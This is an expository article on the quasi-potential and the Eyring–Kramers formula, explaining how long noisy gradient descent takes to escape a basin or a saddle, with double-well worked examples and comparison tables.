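# The quasi-potential and the Eyring–Kramers formula: how long noisy gradient descent takes to leave a basin or a saddle point

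## Noisy descent, basins and saddle points

The quasi-potential and the Eyring–Kramers formula belong to the theory of small random disturbances of deterministic motion. Both describe a process that moves mostly downhill on a surface while subject to weak noise. Without noise, the process would settle at the bottom of the valley where it started, but even weak noise eventually drives it out. The quasi-potential determines how fast the average escape time grows as the noise shrinks, and the Eyring–Kramers formula gives the constant factor multiplying that growth. Chemists and physicists developed the theory for molecules crossing energy barriers. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, which uses noisy estimates of the slope to move downhill on a loss function.

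### Gradient flow and stationary points

Let F be the loss, a smooth function of d real parameters; in the physics literature F is the potential energy. Its gradient ∇F(x), the vector of partial derivatives, points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent repeats the step x → x − η∇F(x), where η is the step size, or learning rate. If η is small and each step counts as a stretch of time of length η, the steps closely follow a smooth curve, the gradient flow:

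dX/dt = −∇F(X)

By the chain rule, the loss along this curve changes at the rate −|∇F(X)|², so it falls wherever the gradient is not zero. Points where the gradient is zero are called stationary points, and a process without noise that starts at one stays there.

Near a stationary point z the behaviour of the flow depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the curvatures of the loss along d perpendicular directions. If h₁, …, h_d are the displacements from z along those directions, then to leading order

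F(z + h) ≈ F(z) + ½(λ₁h₁² + … + λ_d h_d²), and hᵢ(t) ≈ hᵢ(0) e^(−λᵢt).

The displacement shrinks exponentially in directions of positive curvature and grows exponentially in directions of negative curvature. The index of z is the number of negative eigenvalues. A minimum has index zero, a local maximum has index d, and a saddle point has an index in between. If an eigenvalue is zero, higher derivatives determine the behaviour in that direction, and the standard theorems exclude this case. For example, Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues (2004) assume in *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes I* that every eigenvalue is non-zero at the minima and the relevant saddles.

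The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which the gradient flow converges to that minimum. Ecologists picture the basin as a cup and the state of the system as a ball in it. Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, point out that the other cups are irrelevant as long as nothing disturbs the ball, because it cannot reach them. Asking how the process gets from one basin to another makes sense only when there is noise.

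Any continuous path between two minima has to go up before it comes down. The path with the lowest high point typically crosses at a saddle of index one, where the loss curves down in exactly one direction and up in all the others, as at a mountain pass. If the loss curved down in two directions there, one could shift the path sideways along the second direction and cross lower down. The barrier ΔF is the loss at the lowest saddle on the way out minus the loss at the starting minimum.

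### A double well

A one-dimensional loss serves as the running example, the double well that Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, also uses:

F(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2

Its derivative is x³ − x, which vanishes at −1, 0 and 1. The second derivative, 3x² − 1, gives a curvature of 2 at the minima, ±1, and −1 at the top of the barrier between them, 0. The loss is −1/4 at the minima and 0 at the top, so the barrier height is ΔF = 1/4. Every positive starting point flows to 1 and every negative one to −1, so the basins meet at 0.

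In one dimension the barrier top is a local maximum, because there is no second direction in which the loss could rise. It still serves as the saddle, since the loss curves down in exactly one direction there. Adding a second parameter y and a term y²/2 to the loss makes it a true saddle, with curvatures −1 and 1. The boundary between the basins is then the line x = 0, and gradient flow carries every point on that line down to the saddle.

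### The noise equation

Brownian motion is the usual model of noise without memory. Berglund (2021), in *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations*, builds it from a random walk. A walker takes steps of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so after n steps the mean position is 0 and the variance is n. If the walker instead takes n steps per unit of time, each of size 1/√n, the variance at time t is close to t for any n. As n grows, the walk approaches Brownian motion B(t). Three properties define it: B(0) = 0; changes over separate intervals of time are independent; and the change between times s and t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t − s. In d dimensions, each coordinate is an independent Brownian motion.

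Adding this noise to the gradient flow gives the equation behind the Eyring–Kramers formula:

dX = −∇F(X) dt + √(2ε) dB

Physicists call it the overdamped Langevin equation and call ε the temperature. Over a short time Δt, the process moves by −∇F(X)Δt plus a random displacement with variance 2εΔt in each coordinate. The differentials are shorthand for an integral equation, because Brownian paths have no derivative anywhere, but this short-time description is enough for most purposes.

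Because the drift is a gradient, the long-run distribution has an explicit form. The probability density p of the process obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇F + ε∇p).

The density p = exp(−F/ε)/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability one, satisfies ε∇p = −p∇F, so the bracket vanishes everywhere and the density does not change over time. This stationary density is also called the Gibbs distribution, and it exists if F grows fast enough at infinity for Z to be finite. The bracket is, up to sign, the probability current. Because it vanishes, the process is reversible in the long run, meaning that it has the same statistics when run backwards in time. With a general drift, the stationary density need not have an explicit formula and the process need not be reversible.

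Near a minimum with curvatures λᵢ, the stationary density is roughly normal, with variance ε/λᵢ in the i-th direction. For the double well at ε = 0.01, the typical distance from the nearest minimum is about 0.07. The density at the barrier top is e^(−25), or about 10⁻¹¹, times its value at a minimum.

As ε falls, the stationary density concentrates near F's global minima. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Law for the Hypoelliptic Third-Order Langevin Diffusion*, give this as the reason Langevin processes have become a tool for non-convex optimisation, where the loss may have many minima of different depths. But when ε is small, the process also stays trapped near a local minimum for a long time before it makes a rare crossing to another well. This behaviour is called metastability. The stationary density gives the long-run share of time spent in each place, but not how long the process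 must run before those shares hold. In the double well, symmetry puts half the probability on each side for every ε, but the average wait between crossings changes enormously with ε.

Curvature at the minimum is a poor substitute for the barrier, as a lake model in Nolting and Abbott's paper illustrates. The model has two stable phosphorus levels. The curvature at the low level is 0.899 and at the high level 0.797, so by the usual test of stability, the speed of return after a tiny push, the low-phosphorus lake is the more stable of the two. Its barrier, however, is only 0.036, against 0.047 for the high-phosphorus state. In a simulation at temperature 0.02 the lake switched back and forth and spent more of its time at high phosphorus, as the barriers suggest. (A barrier of about twice the temperature is low, which is why a single simulation could show several crossings.)

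### Three ways to write the noise

Conventions differ on whether the noise term includes a factor of √2. It is usually written √(2ε) dB in the Eyring–Kramers literature and √ε dB in much of large-deviation theory, the branch of probability that estimates very rare events. *Ordered Line Integral Methods for Computing the Quasi-potential*, a numerical paper from 2017, also uses √ε dB. Berglund uses the first form in his review of Kramers' law and the second in his lecture notes. For SGD the natural small parameter is the step size η, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent*, write √η with a matrix for the size and shape of the gradient noise. The table takes that matrix to be the identity, so the noise has unit variance in every direction.

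| Noise term | Stationary density proportional to | Exponent of the mean escape time | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(2ε) dB | exp(−F/ε) | ΔF/ε | Eyring–Kramers literature: Bovier and colleagues; Berglund's review |
| √ε dB | exp(−2F/ε) | 2ΔF/ε | Large deviations: Berglund's lecture notes |
| √η dB | exp(−2F/η) | 2ΔF/η | SGD: Hu and colleagues |

The last row comes from matching the rates at which SGD and the Langevin equation add variance. One step of SGD is x → x − η∇f(x; ζ), where ζ is the random choice of data and the noisy gradient ∇f has mean ∇F. If the noise in ∇f has unit variance in each coordinate, a step adds variance η². Each step takes time η, so variance grows at the rate η²/η = η. In the Langevin equation the rate is 2ε, so ε = η/2, and an exponent ΔF/ε becomes 2ΔF/η. Matching variances also gives ε = σ²/2 for the ecologists' notation σ dB; the lake simulation had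 σ = 0.2.

A small error in the exponent matters, because doubling the exponent squares the exponential. Hu and colleagues make a larger error in a remark that quotes the Eyring–Kramers formula with ε = √η, which contradicts their own equation. For the double well with η = 0.01 and unit noise, the correct exponent is 50 and the exponential factor is about 5 × 10²¹. Setting ε = √η gives an exponent of 2.5 and a factor of about 12. Their main theorem on minima does not depend on the remark and has the right scaling, with the logarithm of the escape time growing like 1/η.

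### Two questions about escape

Papers on SGD use the word "escape" for two different events, and in both the question is how long the process takes to leave. In the first, it starts near the bottom of a minimum's basin and has to climb over the lowest pass. In the second, it starts at or near a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but the loss curves down in some direction. Descent can reach a saddle point without any climbing, as it does from anywhere on the line x = 0 in the two-parameter double well.

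Escape times from minima and saddle points differ so much that confusing the two would make an estimate badly wrong. Hu and colleagues analyze both for the diffusion that approximates SGD. They find that the number of steps needed to leave a minimum is exponential in 1/η, while the number needed to leave a saddle grows only slightly faster than 1/η.

The gap comes from the direction of the drift. Around a minimum the drift opposes every outward move, so the process escapes only if an improbable run of noise pushes it all the way up. At a saddle the noise only has to move the process slightly off the balance point, and the drift then carries it away at an exponentially growing speed. In the double well without noise, a process started at 0.01 reaches 0.5 after about 4.1 units of time, and one started a hundred times closer to the top, at 0.0001, takes about 8.7. The time grows with the logarithm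 of the inverse distance from the top. By comparison, the exponential factor in the time to climb out of the same well at ε = 0.01 is e^25, or about 7 × 10¹⁰.

Chemists studied escape over an energy barrier long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1889 Svante Arrhenius built on Jacobus van 't Hoff's account of how temperature affects reaction rates in *On the Reaction Velocity of the Inversion of Cane Sugar by Acids*. According to Pollak and Talkner (2005), in *Reaction rate theory*, van 't Hoff had suggested the exponential dependence on temperature, and Arrhenius added the idea that sugar must pass through a rare "activated" form before it reacts. Henry Eyring estimated the constant in front of the exponential in 1935 by assuming an equilibrium between the reactants and the activated complex at the saddle. In 1940 Hendrik Kramers treated the reaction as the Brownian motion of a particle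 in a field of force, which is the picture behind the Langevin equation, and derived the formula in one dimension. Landauer and Swanson, and also Langer, later extended it to many dimensions in the physics literature. Around 1970 Alexander Wentzell and Mark Freidlin derived the exponent rigorously, even for drifts that are not gradients, but their method did not determine the constant. Bovier and colleagues gave the first full proof of the formula in more than one dimension in 2004, by recasting the escape time as a problem about electrical capacity. Helffer, Klein and Nier soon proved it by a different method, as Bouchet and Reygner recount in *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015).

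## The quasi-potential: the least noise energy that reaches a point

Wentzell and Freidlin found the exponent of the escape time by estimating how likely a noisy process is to follow any given path. When the noise is weak, the paths out of a valley differ so much in probability that the most likely one determines how long escape takes. The estimate is easiest to follow when the process is written in its SGD form, dX = −∇F(X) dt + √η dB, where the temperature is ε = η/2.

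### The action of a path

Take a smooth path φ(t) that runs from time 0 to time T, and write φ′ for its velocity. During a short time Δt, the drift alone would move the process by −∇F(φ)Δt, but the path moves by φ′Δt. The noise has to supply the difference, which is uΔt with

u = φ′ + ∇F(φ).

The vector u is the forcing that the path needs. Noise enters the equation as √η ΔB, so the Brownian increment must equal uΔt/√η. That increment has a normal distribution with variance Δt in each coordinate, and its density at the required value is proportional to

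exp(−|ΔB|²/(2Δt)) = exp(−|u|²Δt/(2η)).

Increments over separate intervals are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add up to an integral:

P(X stays close to φ) ≈ exp(−S(φ)/η), where S(φ) = ½∫₀ᵀ |φ′ + ∇F(φ)|² dt.

S(φ) is the action of the path. It is zero if φ follows the gradient flow and positive otherwise. In *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, Yan (2026) treats this short calculation as the core of the subject and the rest of the theory as working out which path has the smallest action. In terms of temperature, the probability is exp(−S/(2ε)).

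The sign ≈ can't be taken literally, because any single path has probability zero. The rigorous statement is that, for a well-behaved set Γ of paths on [0, T], η log P(X ∈ Γ) tends to minus the smallest action in Γ as η → 0. Only the smallest action matters because, when η is small, the exponential factor falls sharply as the action grows. With η = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as large for an action of 0.5 as for an action of 0.6. Berglund credits the result for pure Brownian motion to Schilder, in 1966, and the extension to processes with drift to Wentzell and Freidlin. The duration T stays fixed while η shrinks, so the estimate does not apply directly to an escape that takes exponentially long.

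### The cheapest way to a point

One can also choose the forcing first and see where it leads. Hu and colleagues define the quasi-potential in this way, and they allow the gradient noise to have any covariance matrix Σ(x), so that the noise term is √η Σ^(1/2) dB. Replace the random noise by a forcing u(t) of one's own choosing:

φ′ = −∇F(φ) + Σ(φ)^(1/2) u, φ(0) = x*, φ(T) = z.

Here x* is the minimum and z is the target. The quasi-potential of z is the least effort that gets there, whatever the duration:

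U(z) = inf ½∫₀ᵀ |u(t)|² dt, over all T > 0 and all forcings u that steer the system from x* to z.

The integral is an energy in the signal-processing sense, the square of the input summed over time. For a gradient drift, this energy is proportional to the difference in loss. For a region D around x*, the quasi-potential of the boundary ∂D is the smallest value of U on it, Ū = min U(z) over z in ∂D.

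If Σ is invertible, each path determines its forcing, u = Σ^(−1/2)(φ′ + ∇F), so U(z) is the smallest value of the action ½∫(φ′ + ∇F)·Σ⁻¹(φ′ + ∇F) dt over all paths from x* to z. The control form also applies when the noise is absent in some directions. The forcing cannot push in those directions, and points that the system cannot reach have infinite quasi-potential.

### Completing the square

For noise of unit strength in every direction, a short calculation gives U explicitly. Expanding the squares shows that

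|φ′ + ∇F|² = |φ′ − ∇F|² + 4 φ′·∇F.

By the chain rule φ′·∇F(φ) is the rate at which the loss changes along the path, so its integral depends only on the endpoints. Halving and integrating gives

S(φ) = ½∫₀ᵀ |φ′ − ∇F(φ)|² dt + 2[F(z) − F(x*)].

The remaining integral cannot be negative, so every path from x* to z has an action of at least 2[F(z) − F(x*)]. A path reaches this bound only if φ′ = +∇F(φ) throughout. Such a path is the noiseless descent from z to x* run backwards at the same speed.

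The factor of 2 has a simple explanation. Suppose the path climbs straight up a slope of steepness g at speed v. The noise has to cancel the drift and also produce the motion, so the forcing is v + g. Covering one unit of distance takes time 1/v and costs

(v + g)²/(2v) = v/2 + g + g²/(2v).

The first term makes a fast climb take more noise energy, and the last term does the same for a slow climb, because the noise has to hold the process up against the slope for longer. The energy is least when v = g. It is then 2g per unit of distance, which adds up to twice the rise in loss.

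Gradient flow approaches x* ever more slowly and never reaches it, so the reversed descent path needs an infinite time to leave x*. A path of finite duration can instead move in a straight line from x* to a point of the descent path at a small distance r, in one unit of time, and follow the reversed descent from there. The straight piece requires noise energy of at most a constant times r², which becomes arbitrarily small as r shrinks. The bound is therefore the infimum, although no path of finite duration attains it.

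Limiting the path to a moderate duration raises the least noise energy only slightly. For the quadratic loss F(x) = x²/2, Yan finds the least energy needed to reach z in a fixed time T from the exact normal distribution of the process at that time. In the units used here, it is z²/(1 − e^(−2T)), which approaches z² as T grows. It exceeds this limit by 16 per cent for T = 1 and by a quarter of one per cent for T = 3.

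The construction works wherever a descent path leads from z to x*, which means everywhere in the basin of x*:

U(z) = 2[F(z) − F(x*)] for z in the basin of x*.

Outside the basin, the right-hand side is still a lower bound, but no path comes close to it. In the double well, a path from −1 to 1 has to climb to 0, which takes noise energy 2 × ¼ = ½, and then slides down without needing any more. So U(1) = ½, although the two minima have the same loss. Ashwin, Creaser and Tsaneva-Atanasova (2022), in *Quasipotentials for coupled escape problems and the gate-height bifurcation*, found the same shape by computing U numerically for a pair of independent two-state units. Inside the starting basin, half of U matched the potential. Beyond the saddle, U stayed constant until the next minimum and then rose again. The quasi-potential at a point therefore depends on the starting minimum.

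### A climb in the double well

The double well also shows how much a path loses by not being the best one. Consider a climb from −1 to 0 at constant speed, taking time T in total. With F′(x) = x³ − x, its action is

S = ½[1/T + 2 × ¼ + T∫₋₁⁰ (x³ − x)² dx] = 1/(2T) + ¼ + 4T/105,

since the integral equals 8/105. The action is large for a hurried climb and also for a slow one. It is smallest at T = √(105/8), about 3.6, where it equals 0.526. The table compares a few such climbs with the optimal path. The last column gives exp(−(S − ½)/η) for η = 0.02, the value that corresponds to the temperature 0.01 used earlier.

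| Path from −1 to 0 | Duration | Action | Probability relative to the optimum, η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed descent | unlimited | 0.500 | 1 |
| Constant speed | 1 | 0.788 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Constant speed | 3.6 | 0.526 | 0.27 |
| Constant speed | 10 | 0.681 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The reversed descent takes infinitely long and spends most of that time near its two ends, where the slope vanishes. The stretch from −0.99 to −0.01 takes only about 6.6 units of time but accounts for 0.4997 of the total action of 0.5. The best constant-speed climb has an action only 5 per cent larger, and at η = 0.02 its probability is still comparable to that of the reversed descent. At η = 0.002 its relative probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and escapes follow the reversed descent closely.

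### The exit theorem

The step from the action of a path to the time of an escape is the Freidlin–Wentzell exit theorem. Let D be a bounded region around x*, and let τ be the first time at which the process leaves it. Aleksian and Villeneuve (2025), in *Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications*, list the standard assumptions, which for a gradient drift amount to these:

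- The gradient flow from any point of D stays in D and converges to x*, so D contains no other stationary point.
- On the boundary of D, the drift −∇F points strictly inwards.
- The Hessian at x* has only positive eigenvalues.
- The drift and the noise vary smoothly with position, and the noise acts in every direction.

Under these assumptions, for any starting point in D,

η log E[τ] → Ū as η → 0.

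The theorem also applies to the exit time itself, not just its mean. For any δ > 0, the probability that τ lies between exp((Ū − δ)/η) and exp((Ū + δ)/η) tends to one. With unit noise, Ū is twice the difference between the lowest loss on the boundary and the loss at x*. Hu and colleagues get their result on escape from minima by applying this theorem to the diffusion that approximates SGD, for a convex region close enough to the minimum that the drift everywhere points back towards it.

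Berglund sketches the proof as a series of repeated attempts. From anywhere in D, the process soon falls into a small neighbourhood of x*. We fix a time T, independent of η and long enough for a nearly optimal path to run from x* to the boundary. The action estimate over this fixed time gives a probability of about p = exp(−Ū/η) that the process leaves D within time T. If the attempt fails, the process is almost certainly back near x*, and a new attempt begins there regardless of what happened before. The number of attempts therefore has approximately a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, and the mean exit time is about T exp(Ū/η). After we take the logarithm and multiply by η, the contribution of T vanishes as η → 0, and so do the other errors in the argument.

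A complete proof also has to rule out faster routes, such as one where the process stays halfway up the slope for a while and leaves from there. This does not speed up the exit, because every path from x* to the boundary has an action of at least Ū, whatever its duration, and staying away from x* for a long time requires forcing throughout.

The result does not depend on the starting point. The process relaxes towards x* in a time of order one but takes exponentially long to escape, so its starting point stops affecting its position long before it leaves.

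A whole basin does not satisfy the assumptions. Its boundary consists of points from which the gradient flow runs along the boundary, usually to a saddle, so the drift there does not point inwards. Berglund deals with this by choosing a region inside the basin whose boundary passes close to the lowest saddle and is higher everywhere else. The exit theorem gives an exponent as close to 2ΔF as one likes, and the time that the process then needs to reach the next minimum is negligible by comparison. In the double-well situation, the mean time to reach the other minimum therefore satisfies

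η log E[τ] → 2ΔF, or equivalently ε log E[τ] → ΔF.

This is the exponential law of van 't Hoff and Arrhenius.

### Where the process leaves and how long it waits

The action also determines where escapes happen. As the noise tends to zero, so does the probability of leaving through any closed part of the boundary where U exceeds Ū. If U has a single lowest point on the boundary, nearly all exits happen near it. For gradient drift with unit noise, this is the boundary point with the lowest loss, and it approaches the lowest saddle as the region expands to fill the basin.

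The picture of repeated attempts suggests a distribution for the waiting time. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and after s/p attempts this is close to e^(−s) when p is small. In 1983, Martin Day proved that the exit time does have this limit:

P(τ > s E[τ]) → e^(−s) for every s > 0.

An exponential waiting time is memoryless, so a process that has already spent a million steps in the basin has the same expected remaining wait as one that has just arrived. The standard deviation equals the mean, so a single simulated escape is weak evidence about the average. About one escape in ten happens before a tenth of the mean time, and about one in twenty takes more than three times the mean.

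Day, in *Mathematical Approaches to the Problem of Noise-Induced Exit*, relates the mean exit time E[τ] to an eigenvalue. The probability that the process is still inside D decays at a long-run rate λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the differential operator for the process with an absorbing boundary. The product λE[τ] tends to one, uniformly over starting points at least a fixed distance from the boundary. Several proofs of sharper formulas for the mean exit time therefore work by studying this eigenvalue. Day proved the relation for boundaries where the drift points strictly inwards. Day's survey describes the case where the boundary is that of a whole basin as not yet worked out.

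### An equation for the quasi-potential

Completing the square relied on noise of equal strength in all directions. For a general covariance Σ(x), one can find U from a differential equation instead. Consider the last instant δt of a cheapest path to z, and let v be its velocity there. Before that instant the path was at z − vδt, and it must have reached that point as cheaply as possible, since otherwise one could improve the whole path. Hence

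U(z) = min over v of { U(z − vδt) + ½(v + ∇F)·Σ⁻¹(v + ∇F) δt },

up to terms smaller than δt. Expand U(z − vδt) as U(z) − ∇U·v δt, cancel U(z) and divide by δt:

0 = min over v of { ½(v + ∇F)·Σ⁻¹(v + ∇F) − ∇U·v }.

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = −∇F + Σ∇U. Substituting this back leaves ½∇U·Σ∇U + ∇U·∇F − ∇U·Σ∇U = 0, or

½∇U·Σ∇U = ∇F·∇U.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for the quasi-potential. Venttsel' and Freidlin (1972), in *Some problems concerning stability under small stochastic perturbations*, gave it for general covariance and used its solution to find the leading exponential term of the exit time. (Venttsel' is another spelling of Wentzell, and their function is twice the U used here.) When Σ is the identity, U = 2F solves the equation, and the velocity formula gives v = ∇F, which is gradient descent in reverse. If the noise has variance σ² in every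 direction, the solution is 2F/σ², so doubling the variance halves the exponent. When the variance differs between directions or places, U is generally not a multiple of the loss, and the exit that needs the least noise energy may not be the lowest pass.

The equation alone does not determine U, because any constant also solves it. For F(x) = x²/2 with unit noise, it is ½(U′)² = xU′, and both U = 0 and U = x² satisfy it and vanish at the minimum. Defining U as the least action selects x². The constant solution describes a path that slides downhill without forcing. In the double well, U equals 2F + ½ from −1 to 0 and is constant from 0 to 1.

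U can also have kinks, where two quite different paths reach the same point with equal action. The gradient ∇U does not exist there, so mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution that still picks out the least action. According to Yan, solving the equation on a grid is feasible mainly in two or three dimensions. For larger systems, numerical methods compute one path at a time. They avoid the unlimited duration by measuring action per unit of length, as in the calculation with the slope g above.

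### Drift that is not a gradient

The definition of U also applies when the drift does not come from a loss. For a general drift b, the forcing is φ′ − b(φ), and the exit theorem holds with the same proof. Without a loss, there is no height to compare, and the quasi-potential takes its place.

With unit noise, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for a general drift is ½|∇U|² + b·∇U = 0. Put differently, the vector Q = b + ½∇U is perpendicular to ∇U wherever U is smooth. The drift therefore splits into two parts,

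b = −½∇U + Q, with Q·∇U = 0.

One part runs straight down the landscape U/2, and the other circulates along its level sets. Nolting and Abbott use U/2 as their landscape because it equals the ordinary potential, up to a constant, when there is one. Without noise, U changes at the rate ∇U·b = −½|∇U|² along a trajectory, so the system never moves uphill.

The uphill path that takes the least noise energy satisfies φ′ = b + ∇U = ½∇U + Q. It reverses the downhill part of the drift but keeps the circulation Q. Suppose that trajectories in the plane spiral clockwise into a stable point. The least-energy escape path then also turns clockwise as it spirals out, because moving with the circulation takes no noise energy. Retracing the descent would mean turning counterclockwise, which would take extra noise energy to oppose the circulation.

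Yan illustrates the difference with the Maier–Stein model, a two-dimensional system whose drift along the horizontal axis is the same as that of the double well. A parameter β controls how far the full drift is from being a gradient. Climbing along the axis from −1 to 0 takes noise energy ½, in the units used here, for every β. Up to β = 3, no other path to the saddle takes less. For larger β, the best path leaves the axis on its way to the saddle and takes less energy. For β between 0 and 3, the drift is not a gradient, but the exponent and the best path are the same as for the gradient system.

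In other systems, the exit that needs the least noise energy can switch from one saddle to another as a parameter changes. Ashwin and colleagues study two bistable units, one of which influences the other. When the influenced unit is active and the other is quiet, the least-energy exit leads to both units being active if the coupling is weak. At a coupling strength of about 0.185, the least-energy exit switches to the saddle that leads back to both being quiet. No stationary point appears or disappears at that value, so an analysis of the noiseless system would not reveal the change.

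The plankton model of Nolting and Abbott has two stable states, A and B, and no potential. After a small disturbance, the model returns to B about twice as fast as to A. But the landscape U/2 rises by 0.007 from A to the saddle and by only 0.001 from B, so A is much harder to leave. In a simulation with noise of size 0.05, the model spent 87 per cent of its time around A. The simulation supports this ranking but does not confirm the exact barriers, because the noise was too strong for the theory to apply to B. Nolting and Abbott's rule of thumb requires the noise variance to be much smaller than the rise in U, but the variance was 0.0025 and the rise from B is only about 0.002.

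How the process divides its time between two attractors in the long run depends on the least noise energy needed to travel in each direction. If U₁₂ is the quasi-potential of attractor 2 for a start at attractor 1, and U₂₁ is the reverse, the long-run shares of time μ₁ and μ₂ satisfy η log(μ₁/μ₂) → U₁₂ − U₂₁. For a gradient system, the value of F at the saddle cancels and the difference is 2[F(x₂) − F(x₁)], which agrees with the Gibbs distribution. With three or more attractors, the process may not spend the most time at the one with the highest escape barrier. In Yan's example on a circle, that attractor is also hard to reach, so the process spends more time at another one.

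### What the exponent leaves undetermined

The exit theorem gives the limit of η log E[τ], which would be the same if the mean time were multiplied by 1,000 or by η⁻⁵. The theorem also doesn't give how small η must be for the limit to be a good approximation.

At a finite noise level, the process can leave mostly through an exit that requires slightly more than the least action, if that exit is much wider. Yan cites the transition to turbulence in plane Couette flow, the flow between two sliding walls, where the rare transitions that researchers observe do not follow the path of least action. If several boundary points share the lowest quasi-potential, the theorem also does not determine how the exits divide among them, as *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem, a Survey* (2014) points out. In a symmetric system, symmetry may determine the division, but otherwise it depends on finer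 detail than the action provides. Day gives an extreme case in which the boundary is a closed orbit of the noiseless system. Moving along the orbit requires no noise energy, so all its points have the same quasi-potential, and the exponent gives no information about where on it the process leaves.

The missing constant in the mean time can be as large or as small as one likes. Stretch the loss sideways by a factor L, so that F_L(x) = F(x/L), and stretch the region D with it. The barrier is unchanged, and so is the exponent 2ΔF/η. Now measure position in units of L, writing Y = X/L. The equation for the stretched loss becomes

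dY = −L⁻²∇F(Y) dt + L⁻¹√η dB.

Measuring time in units of L² as well gives exactly the original equation, including the noise. Every escape from the stretched well therefore takes L² times as long, at every value of η. For example, a double well stretched to ten times its original width has the same quasi-potential at its barrier, but its mean escape time is 100 times as long. The stretching divides all the curvatures by L², and the Eyring–Kramers formula uses these curvatures to compute the constant factor in the mean escape time.

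## The Eyring–Kramers formula: the constant in front of the exponential

Suppose that the loss F has two minima, x* and y*, and that the lowest path between them crosses a single saddle z*. The Langevin process at temperature ε starts at x*, and τ is the time at which it first comes close to y*. The Eyring–Kramers formula for the mean transition time is

E[τ] ≈ (2π / |λ₁(z*)|) · √( |det ∇²F(z*)| / det ∇²F(x*) ) · exp(ΔF/ε).

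The determinant of the Hessian ∇²F is the product of the curvatures, λ₁(z*) is the single negative curvature at the saddle, and ΔF is the barrier. The prefactor, the factor in front of the exponential, depends only on the curvatures of the loss at the minimum and the saddle. The sign ≈ means the ratio of the two sides tends to one as ε → 0. This result is much stronger than the exit theorem, which gives only the limit of ε log E[τ].

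Stretching the loss to F(x/L) multiplies every escape time by L², and the formula reproduces this factor. The stretch divides every curvature by L². The ratio of determinants stays the same, because each determinant is a product of d curvatures, but 1/|λ₁(z*)| grows by a factor of L².

### Conditions

The theorem of Bovier and colleagues needs the following:

- The noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point.
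- F has three continuous derivatives and grows fast enough at infinity.
- F has finitely many minima, and no curvature is zero at the minima or at the relevant saddle.
- The set that stops the clock contains a small ball around every other minimum at least as deep as x*, and it keeps a fixed distance from the saddle.
- The loss and the number of parameters stay fixed while ε tends to zero.

If several saddles share the lowest crossing height, their contributions to the escape rate add, so two identical passes halve the mean time.

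The condition on other minima rules out rare but very long detours. Suppose the process starts in a shallow well with a barrier of 0.2 on the right, where the target lies, and a barrier of 0.3 on the left. Beyond the left-hand barrier is a deep well, and the barrier to return from it is 0.6. The process goes left first with a probability of about e^(−0.1/ε), but then takes about e^(0.6/ε) to return. The detour therefore adds about e^(0.5/ε) to the mean, far more than the e^(0.2/ε) expected from the right-hand barrier alone. Berglund discusses a three-well potential with this behaviour. The formula does give the mean time until the process first reaches either of the other two wells.

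### One dimension: an exact double integral

In one dimension the mean time has an exact expression. Let w(x) be the mean time to reach a point b from a starting point x to its left. During a short time Δt the process uses up Δt and moves by ΔX, so w(x) = Δt + E[w(x + ΔX)]. The displacement has mean −F′(x)Δt and variance 2εΔt. Expanding w to second order and dividing by Δt gives

εw″ − F′w′ = −1, with w(b) = 0.

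Multiplying by e^(−F/ε)/ε turns the left-hand side into the derivative of e^(−F/ε)w′. Two integrations then give

w(x) = (1/ε) ∫ₓᵇ e^(F(z)/ε) [ ∫₋∞ᶻ e^(−F(y)/ε) dy ] dz.

Laplace's method approximates such integrals when ε is small. An integrand like e^(F/ε) is then so concentrated around the highest point of F that a parabola can replace F there, which leaves a Gaussian integral. Take x near the minimum x*, and b well beyond the barrier top z*. The outer integral comes almost entirely from z near z*, and for such z the inner integral already covers the whole well around x*. The two factors are therefore

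∫ e^(−F(y)/ε) dy ≈ √(2πε/F″(x*)) e^(−F(x*)/ε) and ∫ e^(F(z)/ε) dz ≈ √(2πε/|F″(z*)|) e^(F(z*)/ε).

Their product, divided by ε, is

E[τ] ≈ 2π / √(F″(x*) |F″(z*)|) · exp(ΔF/ε),

which is the general formula with d = 1. Stopping the clock at the top itself would cut off half of the second integral and halve the result.

### The double well in numbers

For F(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, the curvature is 2 at the minima and −1 at the saddle point x = 0, so the prefactor is 2π/√2 ≈ 4.44. With unit gradient noise and step size η = 0.05, the temperature is ε = 0.025 and the exponential is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. The mean time to cross from −1 to 1 is then about 98,000. Each SGD step counts as 0.05 units of time, so this is about 2 million steps, if the Langevin equation still describes SGD over such a long run.

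Symmetry makes it easy to check the formula against the exact answer. The inner integrals at z and −z add up to Z = ∫ e^(−F/ε) dy, so the mean time from −1 to 1 is exactly

E[τ] = (1/ε) · (Z/2) · ∫₋₁¹ e^(F(z)/ε) dz.

Both integrals are easy to evaluate numerically.

| ε | η for unit noise | ΔF/ε | Formula | Exact mean time | Formula too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 54.1 | 66.3 | 18% |
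| 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 659 | 730 | 10% |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 10 | 97,900 | 102,100 | 4% |
| 0.0125 | 0.025 | 20 | 2.16 × 10⁹ | 2.20 × 10⁹ | 2% |

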